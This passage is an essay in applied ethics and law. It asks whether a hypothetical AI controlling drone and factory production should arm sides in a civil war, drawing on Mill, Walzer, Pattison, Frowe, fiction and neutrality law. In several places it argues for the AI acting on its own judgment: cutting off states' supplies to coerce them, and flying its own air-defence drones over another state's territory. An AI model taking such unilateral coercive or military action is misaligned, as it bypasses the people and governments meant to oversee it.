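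If the AI overrides the rule to help A, it takes some of the decision away from the country's people, even if it is right to do so. It should then leave them as much of the decision as it can, for example by supplying enough to protect A's cities but not enough to conquer B's region. Doyle adds that those who intervene for humanitarian reasons should accept risks themselves to spare civilians, and should help to rebuild afterwards. An AI that can produce goods cheaply would have little excuse for not helping to rebuild.

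Doyle is more critical of Mill on self-defence. According to Beaumont, Doyle objects that Mill's idea of it contains elements of aggression that would be extremely dangerous today. Beaumont replies that Mill ruled out force against threats that are merely imaginable, such as the possibility that France might one day use the Suez Canal to attack India, which led Britain's prime minister to oppose the canal.

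### Can people win their own war with someone else's drones?

Mill's limit of "moral support" seems to rule out weapons as well as troops, and Beaumont also reads it as ruling out military aid. Walzer is less strict. He wrote mainly about armies crossing borders and accepts some diplomatic and economic pressure.

Walzer's main example even includes foreign arms. Nicaragua's Sandinista rebels lost a first campaign against the Somoza government in September 1978 and won a second in the summer of 1979. In between, they rearmed with some outside help. They also negotiated a broader alliance, whose new members made them commit to what kind of regime they would set up. Walzer argues that if a foreign army had rescued them in 1978, it would have cut these negotiations short, and the rescuer and its favourite faction would have chosen the new regime. He does not say the weapons had the same effect.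 Even with them, the Sandinistas still needed allies and had to make concessions to get them.

It therefore matters how much the equipment leaves for people to do. An army that receives rifles must still recruit people to carry them and find villages willing to feed and hide its fighters. Mill's school stays open, although his test becomes easier to pass, because a better-armed movement can win with fewer supporters. Small drones are not very different so far: as Tollast found in Ukraine, they need skilled people to fly and reprogram them. (Mill would not have objected to arming Ukraine in any case, since it is fighting a foreign army.)

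With enough drones that find their own targets, a few hundred loyal officers might defeat a movement that most of the country supports. Walzer's reply to Doppelt would then fail, because it depends on armies being made up of people who can desert. The winner could also use the drones to rule, without ever having to persuade conscripts to fire on their neighbours.

This makes the fabricators more worrying than A's 200 drones. The drones would soon run out, and A's soldiers would still do most of the fighting. Fabricators that could mass-produce autonomous weapons would gradually free A's government from needing its soldiers, and they would do the same for B.

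But refusing doesn't leave the people to win their own war either. If A has bought its tanks abroad for thirty years, foreign suppliers have already given it an advantage over B, and the AI's refusal would leave that advantage in place. Mill accepted that rebels must overcome whatever force their rulers can raise within the country, including what the public revenue pays for. He did not explain why foreign tanks should count as a domestic force once the treasury has bought them.

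### Matching a foreign backer

B's foreign backer gives the AI a possible reason to supply A. The 1968 *Star Trek* episode "A Private Little War" depicts this kind of supply. On a planet whose people fight with bows, the Klingons, rivals of the human-led Federation, secretly give the villagers flintlock guns. Kirk, a starship captain who once lived with the hill people the villagers are fighting, decides to give the hill people the same guns. His doctor objects and asks what happens if the Klingons send something better. Kirk answers that he will match it exactly, because a balance of power is the only policy that preserves both peoples. After villagers murder his wife, the hill people's leader, who had refused to kill, demands many more guns.

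In the episode, matching the other side's arms restores the hill people's control of their own war only in the sense that neither side can now wipe out the other. The hill people had not wanted a war with guns, and from then on Kirk and the Klingons will decide how deadly it becomes. The script openly compares this with the wars of twentieth-century Asia, and American troops were in Vietnam when the episode was broadcast. Walzer (2007), in *Mill's "A few words on non-intervention"*, recalls that almost every American leader of the time repeated Mill's claim by saying that Vietnamese freedom depended on the Vietnamese themselves, so it is evidently easy to profess non-intervention while intervening.

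Counter-intervention still gives the AI a limit it could apply. If B's backer has sent B attack drones, the AI may send A only enough air defence to offset them. The Sandinistas kept to a similar limit, asking only for equipment to match what the government received. The fabricators don't fit within this kind of limit, because their output grows while what they were meant to offset stays the same. It is also hard to measure how much a delivery offsets. Fifty anti-aircraft missiles may cancel out one squadron or end a war, and each supplier will tend to see its own deliveries as a response to the other's.

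Mill hoped to avoid this sort of contest by having England threaten counter-intervention so credibly that Russia would stay out. An AI with a near-monopoly might be able to enforce non-intervention more directly. If B's backer relied on the AI for engines or chips, the AI could refuse further deliveries unless the backer left the war. That would do more for the people of both regions than arming A to match B.

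### Is a technological gap a reason to withhold?

Kirk is supposed to obey the Prime Directive, *Star Trek*'s rule against interfering in the natural development of other societies, especially less advanced ones. This adds to Walzer's position the claim that a supplier has more reason to withhold the further ahead it is. Mill believed nearly the reverse, that less advanced peoples had less right to be left alone. Yet Mill's view and the Prime Directive both place societies on a single scale of progress. The Prime Directive also assumes that each society has a natural path that gifts would disturb, which is hard to believe of any country that has traded with its neighbours for centuries.

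There are better reasons for caution. People can't easily foresee the effects of a machine far beyond anything they could have designed. They may be unable to repair or replace it, which makes them dependent on the supplier. It may also arrive before they have any laws or habits for controlling it. These reasons apply to particular goods, not to whole societies. For example, A and B both know what drones do, but neither has governed a country with factories that can copy themselves.

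In *Hard to Be a God* (1964), by the Soviet novelists Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, historians from a prosperous future Earth work undercover in a medieval kingdom on another planet, under a rule that they must not impose their own solution by force. One of them, posing as a nobleman named Rumata, can rescue a few of the scholars whom a minister's thugs are hunting down. He asks a local doctor what people should request from a god. The doctor first suggests plenty of food. Rumata answers this and each later suggestion by saying that the strong would take it from the weak or that people would spoil it in some other way. The doctor finally asks the god to leave humanity to go its own way, and Rumata says he pities people too much to do that.

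The rebel leader Arata knows what Rumata is and asks him for "lightning", meaning his weapons. Rumata refuses because he expects that the victorious rebels would become new lords with serfs of their own. Arata complains that merely knowing such an ally exists has weakened him. He used to fight every battle as if it were his last, but now he saves himself for the decisive ones he expects Rumata to join. He wants Rumata either to help or to leave for good.

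Arata's complaint makes Mill's argument count against half-hearted refusals. A's commanders may hold back while the AI considers their request, much as families might stay in the city waiting for promised buses. Rumata's restraint collapses when the woman he loves is killed, and he cuts his way through the city with a sword. An AI might not break down like that, but if it kept the rule only because it felt nothing for the people in the war, it would be a poor judge of when to make an exception.

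Banks's *Look to Windward* (2000) depicts the opposite policy. The Culture, a rich society run by artificial intelligences called Minds, often interferes in other societies to improve them, and on the whole it succeeds. But when it secretly helps opponents of another species' caste system into power, it causes a civil war that kills billions. A novelist can make any plan fail, so the story is no evidence that a real AI would misjudge a society so badly. It does suggest that a good average record would not satisfy the survivors of an intervention that failed, particularly if nobody had asked them. A's request at least makes the AI's part public, so people can argue about it beforehand.

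### What people lose to a superior mind

Even an intervention that goes well may leave people worse off in some way. In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky argues that the problem with the Culture is the presence of the Minds, whether or not they meddle. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books, who defeats the White Witch while the four children meant to be the heroes are "just along for the ride". People in the Culture ask a Mind when they want something, and a Mind could do better at anything they do. Yudkowsky asks readers whether they would prefer the same health, wealth and freedom without the Minds. He would, and he counts this as one reason not to create a sentient superintelligence.

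Yudkowsky's fear is close to the one Walzer raises with his case of the Swedish chemical. Walzer fears that the institutions would not be the people's own, while Yudkowsky fears that the people would have nothing important left to do. If the AI won the war for A in a week, A's citizens would have their country back, but their own courage would have made no difference, and they would owe their country to a machine that could do the same again.

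How much this should count depends on what A's people get in exchange. Yudkowsky's comparison holds everything else equal, whereas A may be choosing between a victory it didn't earn and losing its cities. He also treats rescue as a separate case, in which you save people as fast as possible and are then done. On his view, the AI shouldn't hold back the buses so that A's army can have the satisfaction of breaking the siege by itself. His worry applies more strongly after the war, because an AI that drafted A's constitution and settled the status of B's region would take over the decisions that people most need to make for themselves.

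One reader of his essay objected that the Culture's humans need the Minds to protect them from people who seek power through war. A's position is roughly the same. But protecting people from conquest doesn't require running everything else for them.

### Adults who have asked for help

Suppose A's elected parliament considers these arguments, decides that the risks of dependence are better than defeat, and votes to ask the AI again. If the AI still refuses because the struggle will strengthen A's people, it is being paternalistic, since it is overriding their choice for their own good. Mill himself gave the best-known argument against paternalism in *On Liberty*, published in the same year as his essay on non-intervention. Beaumont quotes its principle that a person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant" for forcing him to do anything.

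Mill was not quite inconsistent, because his principle is about compulsion, and a country that declines to send troops compels nobody. Someone who refuses to lend a friend money to teach him thrift may be insufferable, but he hasn't taken away the friend's freedom. A near-monopolist AI has less of an excuse, because its opinion about what will improve A's character determines what technology A can have. If it withholds technology for that reason, it also leaves A's people to learn from a war in which many of them will die.

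Walzer would ask who is making the request. He allows that rebels with clear majority support could in principle invite a foreign army, but thinks that by the time they have that support they no longer need the army. But as Wasserstrom observed, a modern state can control its citizens without their consent, and a majority without air defence can lose to a minority with aircraft. The eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel gave such requests more weight. As Beitz explains, Vattel thought that when an oppressed people asks for foreign help, the request shows that the state has lost the unity on which its right against interference depends. But B could use this argument as easily as A, and armed groups often ask for help on behalf of people they have never consulted.

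The charge of paternalism therefore rules out only some of the reasons for refusing. The AI shouldn't withhold technology from A on the grounds that hardship is good for A's people, or that they aren't advanced enough to be trusted with the technology. It may still withhold it for the sake of people who never agreed to the request, including the villagers under A's strike drones and A's own dissidents, who might face a government that no longer needed soldiers.

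## When may an outsider arm one side?

The villagers in B's region never agreed to A's request for strike drones, and some of them will probably die if the AI grants it. Few philosophers conclude that nobody may ever fight, even though wars always kill people who had no say in them. Just war theory, the main Western tradition on the morality of war, sets conditions that a side must meet before it fights. It deals mostly with rulers who send their own soldiers. But *Ours to question why* (Fabre 2025) points out that a government that arms its allies provides the means of killing, and that people who take the presumption against killing seriously must justify supplying the weapons.

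### Six conditions

Most versions of the theory include these six, and each works differently when an outsider sends equipment.

- **Just cause.** A side needs a reason grave enough to justify killing, such as defence against aggression. A supplier that nobody has attacked must rely on the recipient's cause, or on an aim of its own such as stopping a massacre.
- **Necessity.** War must be the morally best way to achieve the just aim, given its chance of success and its likely harms. The supplier may have better options than the recipient. A besieged city might have to fight, whereas the AI could also evacuate it.
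- **Proportionality.** The harm must not be excessive in relation to the good. Harm to people who are liable to it, meaning that they have lost their right against it by, say, joining an unjust attack, doesn't count. A supplier has to estimate harms that others will choose to cause, including whoever gets hold of the weapons later.
- **Prospect of success.** The fighting must have a reasonable chance of achieving its aim. The supplier changes that chance with every delivery, and a shipment just large enough to keep a losing side in the field may do more harm than none.
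- **Right intention.** The just cause must be the real reason for acting. A supplier might arm the right side mainly to make money or to test its drones in combat.
- **Legitimate authority.** Whoever wages the war must be entitled to do so for the people they claim to defend. The supplier also needs some entitlement to take part.

The accounts of necessity and proportionality here follow McMahan (2024), in *Just War Theory and the Russia-Ukraine War*.

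### Pattison's objections to arming rebels

In *The Ethics of Arming Rebels*, Pattison (2015) found almost no philosophical work on the subject, although several states were then arming opponents of the Syrian government. He defines rebels as people who take up arms against their established government for political ends, whether to resist a massacre or merely to gain power. He argues that outsiders should generally not arm them, and gives three objections to doing so.

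Pattison's "rebel-risk" objection is that outsiders often can't tell who the rebels are, whether they will fight within the rules, or whether they would govern better than the people they want to replace. A state can train its own soldiers in the law of war and court-martial them, but it can do little to control rebels except stop supplying them. Pattison cites research suggesting that rebels with foreign sponsors are more likely to attack civilians, because they don't depend on civilians for support. He also holds that a supplier does harm rather than merely allowing it, because its weapons help to produce the harm. He concludes that the presumption against supplying arms should be stronger than the presumption against going to war.

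The escalation objection is that arming one side will lead the other to look for more weapons too, or to crack down harder. Pattison relies on a study by Matthew Moore of 114 civil wars between 1946 and 2002, in which no rebel group received major conventional weapons without the government also getting arms from somewhere else. This is weaker evidence of escalation than it seems, since most governments buy weapons whether or not anyone is arming rebels. Moore also found that arming either side generally led to more bloodshed and didn't end the war any sooner, which is more worrying.

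The philosopher Ned Dobos thinks a supplier need not answer for what its opponents do in reply. He argues that people may defend their basic rights however others react, and that the same goes for those who help them. Pattison imagines that Britain arms a just rebellion in Sudan, China then arms the government, and many more innocent people die. He would give those deaths somewhat less weight because China chose to cause them, but he still thinks Britain acted wrongly if it could foresee them. An AI that forecasts well has even less excuse than Britain, because it foresees more.

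Pattison's third objection is diffusion, the spread of weapons beyond the people they were meant for. In 2014, ISIS reportedly picked up American weapons dropped for the Kurds it was fighting near Kobani. After a war, small arms pass to criminals and into later conflicts. Pattison also cites research finding that theft from government stockpiles is one of the main ways rebels arm themselves. The drones in A's depots could therefore end up with B.

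Pattison (2015), in *Intervening in conflicts*, examines three reasons for arming rebels instead of sending troops, and finds none of them weighty. The first is that sending weapons is cheaper and keeps the supplier's own soldiers out of danger, but he thinks states can justifiably favour their own citizens only a little. The second is that rebels have chosen to fight, but many foreign soldiers are volunteers too. The third is that rebels stand to benefit, but people who have lived under a brutal regime may still be worse off after winning than the foreigners who could have helped them. Pattison thinks both policies are usually bad, but that sending troops is likely to be the better of the two, because a state can control its own forces more closely than the arms it gives away.

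The AI has no soldiers to protect, so the usual reason for handing over weapons instead of fighting doesn't apply. It could keep the air-defence drones and fly them over A's cities itself, just as it could keep the buses and offer rides. This would answer much of the rebel-risk objection, but the AI would then be fighting in the war.

### Why Pattison allows exceptions

Pattison thinks arming rebels may sometimes be justified, for example when the supplier knows them well and has real influence over them. Arming them may also be the only feasible response to mass killing, and in that case the risk to innocent people may be worth taking. He suggests the Bosnian Muslims in the 1990s and the opponents of apartheid in South Africa as possible examples. Even then, the supplier's main motive must be to protect people, and the supplier should have no less violent options left.

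Pattison argues that it can be right to arm rebels whose war is unjust. Part of an unjust war may be just, as when rebels protect a refugee camp from government troops. A war can also change over time, and he thinks it might have been permissible to arm Syria's more moderate rebels before the conflict became sectarian.

His boldest exception allows an outsider to arm rebels who are in the wrong throughout the war. A government has little reason to bargain with a weak rebel force, because concessions would encourage others and tolerating the rebels may be less of a burden than defeating them. If an outsider sends the rebels heavier weapons, both sides may give up hope of victory and negotiate. The supplier doesn't want these rebels to win, and the settlement may be nothing like what they fought for.

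The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since what matters is what the supplier can expect its weapons to do. But it applies only if the weapons end the war, and Pattison's own escalation objection is that they usually prolong it. He admits this and expects the exception to be rare, partly because some fighters profit from the war and don't want a settlement. He also says little about the deaths of the government's soldiers. If they are fighting justly, they aren't liable to attack, and each one killed counts as an innocent death. An AI that armed B to make A negotiate over B's region would be helping to kill soldiers who were defending A's cities.

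### Finlay on helping a popular revolt

Finlay, in *Assisting Rebels Abroad*, is more favourable to outside help, partly because he uses "rebels" to mean only armed groups whose revolution could bring about a democracy that respects human rights. He holds that a government should protect its own people from oppression, that competent leaders among them may rebel if it doesn't, and that foreigners may step in only if the rebellion fails or is likely to fail. Outsiders therefore have a right to help only when a justified rebellion needs it.

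Finlay shares Mill's view that people must work out their own politics, but argues that a government's weapons can distort this as much as a foreign army can, by keeping an unpopular minority in power. He concludes that outsiders may offset the government's advantage in arms. He draws on Mikhail Tukhachevsky, a Red Army commander who wanted to support communist revolutions abroad. Tukhachevsky thought that a workers' revolt would at first have no officers or equipment, and that the regular army would crush it. If outsiders held off that first attack, ordinary soldiers would begin to desert, until the rebels' military strength matched their popular support.

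This leaves a supplier with a dilemma about how much to send. If it aims at victory, it may shorten the war and save lives, but the defeated soldiers may never accept the new order, which is then less likely to last. If it only evens out the forces, people have time to change sides, but the killing goes on longer. Finlay offers no formula for choosing. The choice would be especially uncomfortable for an AI that could end the war in a week, because if it only evened out the forces, it would be letting people die for the sake of a sounder democracy later.

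Finlay judges rebel leaders by six tests:

- whether they have a credible strategy;
- whether they can command their own side;
- whether they try to obey the rules of war;
- whether the people they fight for consent to their leadership;
- whether they know what those people are willing to risk;
- whether their aims are sincere and just.

A supplier should follow the lead of a group that does well on all six. Where rival groups compete, waiting for a winner can be a mistake. In Syria, al-Qaeda's allies had more money and better weapons than the moderates, so fighters joined them, including some who didn't share their beliefs. Finlay therefore suggests backing the most promising group early, but admits that this gives the outsider a large part in deciding who leads the revolt.

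Finlay also finds it hard to say how many deaths such help could justify. Outsiders who save a thousand people from a massacre may not kill more than a thousand innocent people to do it. But a new democracy might protect people for generations, and nobody can say how many lives that is worth. An AI that gave enough weight to the next hundred years of good government in A could excuse almost any number of deaths this year. It would be safer to justify supplying weapons only by the people they protect now.

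Finlay's argument gives only limited support for arming B. Nobody has shown that B wants democracy or that the people of its region support it, and B's foreign backer may already have made up for A's advantage in arms.

### Who has to agree?

The requirement of legitimate authority is usually read as allowing only states, and perhaps groups that hope to become states, to wage war. This would forbid a stateless people from resisting genocide. In *Civil War and Revolution*, Parry considers requiring instead that fighters have the consent of the people they fight for, and tests this idea with cases about a lift.

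In one hypothetical case, Agatha is sawing through the cable of a lift to kill Victor, who is inside. Richie could shoot her, but Victor is committed to non-violence and refuses his help. Parry thinks Richie should respect that refusal. If four other people are in the lift and they all refuse help, but Victor asks to be saved, Richie may shoot, because the other four can't give up Victor's life for him. This means a majority can't veto the defence of someone's life.

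Parry argues that majorities matter in two other ways. Some rights, such as a people's right to territory or self-government, belong to a group, so no single member can authorise a war to defend them. Consent also affects proportionality. Suppose that saving five people is just enough to justify killing one bystander, a ratio Parry uses for illustration. Air defence that would save 500 people could then justifiably kill up to 100 bystanders. If 200 of the 500 would rather surrender than be defended this way, their lives no longer help to justify the killing, and the limit falls to 60. People who accept the risk of being killed themselves can raise the limit again.

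This separates two aims that A's government would probably treat as one. Anyone in A's cities may accept protection from B's bombs, even if their neighbours object. But A's hold on B's region is a matter of collective rights, and Parry's account leaves open whether the relevant group is the whole country or the region. Until that is settled, the AI has no clear authority to help A keep the region by force.

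Parry also asks whether rebels need a weightier cause than a state resisting invasion. Cécile Fabre has argued that they don't. Parry adds that a state that harms its own citizens betrays a special duty to protect them, so a lesser injustice might be enough to justify war. But he doubts that denying people self-government is enough by itself. He imagines a button that would give such a people a working state but kill 5,000 of the regime's soldiers and police and 1,000 civilians, and he is inclined to think that pressing it would be wrong. So B probably lacks a just cause for war if A's harsh rule only involves denying the region a parliament, but it has one if A's police are killing people there.

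### Could the supplier save people some other way?

In *Why We (Usually) Shouldn't Fund Rebellions*, Frowe imagines that a state called Westland funds a justified revolt in Eastland, when the same money would save more lives if spent on preventing disease. She argues that Westland wrongs both the people it leaves to die of disease and the innocent people the rebels kill. The rebels can defend those killings as the only way to save their people, but Westland could have saved lives by preventing disease instead. Frowe compares Westland to someone who kicks a live grenade towards a bystander when he could have kicked it into an empty building. She thinks funding nearly any real rebellion is wrong for this reason. *Liability for Wrongful Assistance* (Frowe 2022) also challenges the common view that arming rebels is a safe middle course between doing nothing and risking one's own troops.

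A reader commented on her post that resisting aggressors has value beyond the lives it saves. That may be true, but it is hard to see how that value would justify an innocent bystander's death.

Frowe's argument about disease depends on Westland being unable to afford both policies. An AI that can make vaccines and drones cheaply often won't have to choose between them. Her point about the bystander still applies, though. If buses and air defence would protect the trapped civilians without strikes on B's villages, the AI can't justify the strikes as a way of protecting those civilians.

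A supplier might also argue that if it refused, A would just buy drones elsewhere. A near-monopolist can't make this argument, and Frowe and Matheson, in *A Symposium on The Ethics of Indirect Intervention*, report James Christensen's view that it often fails for other sellers too. A seller who offers weapons to an oppressive government shows its victims that he doesn't care about them. Ten states can make such an offer even if the government buys from only one, and each offer adds to the insult. The insult is a far smaller harm than death, but it gives the AI a reason not to offer A strike drones while it is still deciding whether to supply them.

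### What remote control can't prevent

Pattison's objections assume that the supplier loses track of its weapons once they cross the border. An AI might be able to track its drones, check their targets and switch them off.

| Harm | What remote control and good information could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| B captures drones, or one of A's officers sells them | Find them and disable them | The new owner can cut the link and reuse the motors and explosives |
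| A attacks civilians | Block flights over villages and check each strike | Mistakes about who is a civilian, and attacks with A's other weapons |
| The drones outlast the war | Shut them down at a ceasefire | Copied designs, and pilots who know how to use them |
| A ignores the agreed limits | Stop repairs, updates and deliveries | Any drones that A has already reprogrammed |

A's other weapons are probably the most serious problem. If the AI's drones guard the capital, A can move its own guns and aircraft to B's region. A might then kill more villagers than before even though every drone stayed within its limits, and the AI would have helped make that possible. The AI could watch for such movements and make further deliveries conditional on A not making them, but it couldn't control those weapons.

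Remote control also couldn't stop B's backer from sending more weapons in reply. With better forecasts, the AI might know when to expect this, but forecasts of what A's leaders will do after a victory would be less reliable, because those leaders may not have decided yet. Anyone who broke into the control system could also ground all 200 drones at once, or perhaps redirect them, which is a risk that ordinary weapons don't carry.

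### Ukraine and the defence of a state under invasion

Pattison excludes resistance to foreign occupation from his argument because he regards it as a war of liberation, not a rebellion. The objections are usually weaker when a state is resisting an invasion, because outsiders know the government, its army has a chain of command and courts, and it is easier to tell who is in the wrong. McMahan calls Ukraine's war against Russia a model of just defence. Philosophers have disagreed mainly about how much risk that defence could justify.

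In April 2022, the linguist and political critic Noam Chomsky argued for a settlement in which Ukraine would become neutral, give the Donbas region a high level of autonomy and leave Crimea out of the negotiations. He feared that the war would destroy Ukraine and that it would become nuclear. McMahan thinks these fears need different answers. He believes that Ukrainians have the right to decide whether to bear the dangers of war or submit to Russia. He says something similar, with serious reservations, about cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs that may kill children years later. Since the ground war was on Ukrainian soil, one can argue that Ukraine should decide whether to use them.

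This is persuasive for adults who choose to fight on, but less so for the child who may pick up a bomblet, or for villages at the front whose people might prefer to give in. McMahan concedes that people in Kyiv may see things differently from those living where most of the fighting is. If Parry is right that a majority can't give up someone else's life, the recipient's consent doesn't make dangerous weapons acceptable for everyone who will live among them.

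Nuclear war would threaten people everywhere, so Ukraine can't accept that risk on their behalf. McMahan concludes that proportionality rules out sending NATO troops, but that continuing to send types of weapons already in use carries little nuclear risk. He accepts the unwelcome consequence that an aggressor's threat can be terrible enough to make it wrong to defend the victim. But yielding too readily would teach other aggressors to make the same threats.

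Braun (2025), in *Germany, Weapons for Ukraine, and "Jus ad Vim"*, describes how Germany acted on this worry. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas had warned in May 2022 that escalation could become uncontrollable past a certain threshold. Germany's chancellor, Olaf Scholz, hesitated to send lethal weapons, then gradually sent more and better ones, but he refused to supply Taurus cruise missiles through the end of his term. Sir Patrick Sanders, a former head of the British army, thinks the West sometimes overestimated how Russia would react. Sending weapons in small steps lets a supplier learn from each reaction, but people who need the weapons may die waiting.

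### Does the supplier owe its side victory?

Scholz said Russia must not win and Ukraine must not lose. Braun takes this to mean that the best achievable result might be to contain Russia without restoring all of Ukraine's territory. He sees a danger that the war would then never end, because suppliers would always send enough to prevent Ukraine's defeat but never enough for it to win. Their support might also run out after an election, and the aggressor could gain by waiting.

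*The Ethics of Arming Rebels and U.S. Policy* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2016), a reply to Pattison, raises the question of whether a state that has encouraged rebels to fight on must make sure they win. It reports that one reason the United States hesitated to back Syrian rebels fully was its reluctance to take on this burden. The case for such a duty is that people who expect help may turn down peace terms and expose their families to reprisals.

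But a supplier can't owe its side something it would be wrong to provide. If winning would require taking nuclear risks or conquering people who want to be left alone, having sent the first shipment doesn't make either permissible. A duty to secure victory would also require the supplier to send more and more as its side did worse, which is when more weapons are least likely to help.

The supplier should tell its side beforehand what it will send, for how long, and what would make it stop, and then keep to those terms. When it does stop, it should help the people who relied on it to negotiate, retreat or leave. An AI with its own factories is less likely than a democracy to run short of stocks or lose interest. But its developer or a government might still shut it down, and A's commanders need to know that before they turn down a ceasefire.

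### A's 200 drones

A is right to defend its cities but wrong to rule B's region as it does, so the AI can't use a single judgment of A's cause to decide on the whole order. Pattison points out that an unjust war can have just parts. By the same reasoning, a defensive war can have unjust parts. The AI should therefore consider what each group of drones would be used for.

Air defence over A's cities comes closest to meeting all six conditions. It protects people from an attack that A didn't start, and it mostly destroys machines, although wreckage can kill people on the ground. It also has a good chance of success, because it only needs to keep enough bombs off the city while the buses run, not to win the war. The AI should send interceptor drones or fly them itself. Flying them itself is safer, if A agrees, because A could convert them for strikes. The AI should tell A that deliveries will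 stop if A moves its own guns against villages in B's region.

Strike drones for use against B's forces around the cities are harder to justify. Fighters who are attacking a city unjustly are legitimate targets, but the people living around them are not. A delivery of 200 small attack drones would probably score about sixty hits, which are unlikely to decide the war and might lead B's backer to send a larger delivery. The AI should supply the drones only if air defence can't hold, and only for use on ground B has seized outside its home region.

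The AI should refuse to give A strike drones for use inside that region. The drones would expose villagers to attack and help A restore the rule that gives the villagers a grievance. The drawback of refusing is that B could launch attacks from the region more safely. That might justify an exception for a launcher that the AI has itself seen firing from open country, but not a general permission for A to choose targets there.

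The AI should not give B strike drones either. But if A bombs the region's villages, the AI should be as impartial in providing air defence as in allocating bus seats. It could protect the villages without arming B's fighters by keeping the air-defence drones and flying them over the villages itself.

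## What does the law require of those who supply a side at war?

A state that flew air-defence drones over the villages in B's region would probably break international law, even if it only wanted to stop A from bombing them, because it would be using force on A's territory without A's consent. But the same state could usually send A interceptor drones if A asked for them. Compared with just war theory, the law depends less on which side is in the right and more on who asked for help, what the supplier sent and how much the supplier knew.

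### Helping rebels and helping governments

In the 1980s, the United States trained, armed and paid the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's new Sandinista government. It also mined Nicaraguan waters. Nicaragua sued, and the International Court of Justice (1986), the United Nations court for disputes between states, ruled against the United States. The United States had argued that it was protecting El Salvador, where Nicaragua had allegedly armed rebels.

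The Court held that intervention is unlawful when it coerces a state over something the state may decide for itself, such as its political system. It distinguished several kinds of help to rebels:

- **Humanitarian aid** is lawful if the giver offers it to everyone in need, not just to the rebels and their dependants.
- **Money** for the rebels' war is unlawful intervention, though not in itself a use of force.
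- **Weapons and training** are unlawful intervention, and can also amount to a threat or use of force.
- **Sending armed bands** across a border can be an armed attack, if the violence is on the scale of an attack by regular troops.

Other states may use force in a state's defence only if that state has suffered an armed attack and asks for their help. Supplying weapons to rebels is not an armed attack, so the arms that reached El Salvador could not justify American force against Nicaragua. The Court also held that one outsider's intervention does not allow another to respond with an intervention involving force. Helping Hungary's rebels once Russia had helped Austria, as Mill suggested, would therefore probably be unlawful today if the help included weapons.

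The Court treated intervention at a government's request as already allowable, and reasoned that little would remain of the principle of non-intervention if an opposition's request were enough too. It found no general right to back an opposition whose cause seems worthy, partly because states that had done so had not claimed a legal right to. It did not address decolonisation. A request from A can therefore make a delivery of drones lawful, but a request from B cannot, however harshly A rules the region.

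This rule favours whoever holds the capital, which was the critics' complaint about Walzer. In 1975 the Institut de Droit International, a society of international lawyers, proposed the more even-handed rule that outsiders should assist neither side in a civil war. Governments have nevertheless continued to invite and receive foreign help.

Nicaragua also complained about withholding. The United States had ended economic aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent and then banned trade altogether. The Court did not consider any of this unlawful intervention, since a state need not keep trading with another unless it has committed to. But the two countries had signed a treaty of friendship and commerce in 1956, and the Court found in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* that the trade ban broke it. A promise makes refusal harder to justify, as it does in the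 ethics of rescue. The ruling is less helpful for judging a near-monopolist, because Nicaragua could still sell its sugar elsewhere. If an AI told A to change its constitution or lose all access to advanced goods, that would look much more like coercion.

### Neutral states and private sellers

The law of neutrality governs how states outside a war treat those fighting it. Much of it dates from two conventions signed at The Hague in 1907. The one on naval war forbids neutral states from supplying a belligerent, directly or indirectly, with warships, ammunition or "war material of any kind whatever". *Mandatory Neutrality Law in Contemporary Perspective* (Tang, 2026) explains that the ban also applies to war on land.

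Private firms have much more freedom. The other convention, *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907), does not require a neutral state to stop anyone from exporting arms to a belligerent or letting it use their telephone cables and radio equipment. If the state restricts either activity, it must restrict both sides equally and make the owners of the cables and radio equipment do the same.

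The freedom to sell arms may be narrower now than it looks, because most governments license arms exports. Tang argues that to "supply" means to make available, so a state that approves a private sale may be supplying the weapons indirectly. If so, a government that licensed the AI to send drones to A would be in much the same position as one that sent them itself. This is quite a broad reading, since the 1907 text expressly lets private arms exports continue, but licensing a sale is certainly more than failing to prevent one.

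Tang also holds that neutrality law doesn't apply to civil wars. While B fights as an independent movement, outside states that arm A are bound only by the other rules. If the army of B's backer joins in, the war becomes one between states, and neutrality law applies. So outside states' freedom to arm A seems to shrink just when a foreign army attacks A. This odd result is behind a long dispute about aggression.

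### Ukraine and "qualified neutrality"

More than 30 states have sent Ukraine military supplies since Russia's full-scale invasion, according to *The Principle of Separation and the Law of Neutrality*. Supporters of qualified neutrality say that a neutral state may supply a victim of aggression in this way without breaching its duties or joining the war. The Lieber Institute's *"Strict" versus "Qualified" Neutrality* describes supporters of strict neutrality as wanting the same rules for both sides unless the United Nations has acted.

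The qualified view goes back to the Pact of Paris of 1928, in which states renounced war as an instrument of national policy. Its supporters argue that if aggression is illegal, an aggressor can't demand that neutrals treat it as the equal of its victim. *Neutral Arms Transfers and the Russian Invasion of Ukraine* (Clancy, 2023) traces how the United States came to use this argument. In 1934 the jurist Hersch Lauterpacht objected that lawyers couldn't abolish neutrality by interpretation when governments had declined to change it. But in 1941 he wrote the memo behind the US Attorney-General's speech defending arms for Britain. By then the United States had traded Britain 50 old destroyers for 99-year leases on bases.

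Clancy concludes that qualified neutrality isn't current law. When he wrote, no state had invoked it to justify arming Ukraine, and among the military manuals he surveyed, only the American one endorsed it. The suppliers were therefore breaking their neutral duties unless they had an excuse. He rejects collective self-defence because sending weapons isn't itself a use of force on Ukraine's behalf. The other possible excuse, countermeasures, is more promising. A countermeasure is a proportionate breach of a state's own duties, meant to push a wrongdoer back into compliance, but it is unsettled whether uninjured states may take one. A state that pleads an excuse also admits the breach, so its conduct can't help to create a new rule permitting such supplies.

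Other writers' conclusions are closer than their starting points suggest. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, in the Lieber Institute's *Neutrality in the War against Ukraine*, grants that the suppliers seem to be violating neutrality, but reports that several states strongly hold the qualified view. Schmid (2025), in *Optional but not qualified*, argues that a state may decline to be neutral but can't claim to be neutral while favouring one side. Tang thinks neutrality is compulsory, because states disagree about who the victim is and would otherwise arm their friends, as she believes they did in Iraq and Yemen. But she counts Ukraine among the few clear cases, and accepts that states can probably give proportionate help to the victim of a breach of *jus cogens*, the small set of rules, including the ban on aggression, that no agreement can set aside.

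The countermeasures route seems the best of these. It requires the supplier to name the wrong it is responding to and to stop when that wrong stops. These requirements would be useful for an AI supplying several wars at once, which might otherwise decide for itself which side is the victim in each. Strict neutrality would leave a country that has no arms factories to face an aggressor that has many.

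### What the Arms Trade Treaty forbids

*The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) applies to peacetime and civil-war sales as well, but only to states that have joined it. Russia and the United States have not. Article 6 forbids a state to authorise a transfer in three situations:

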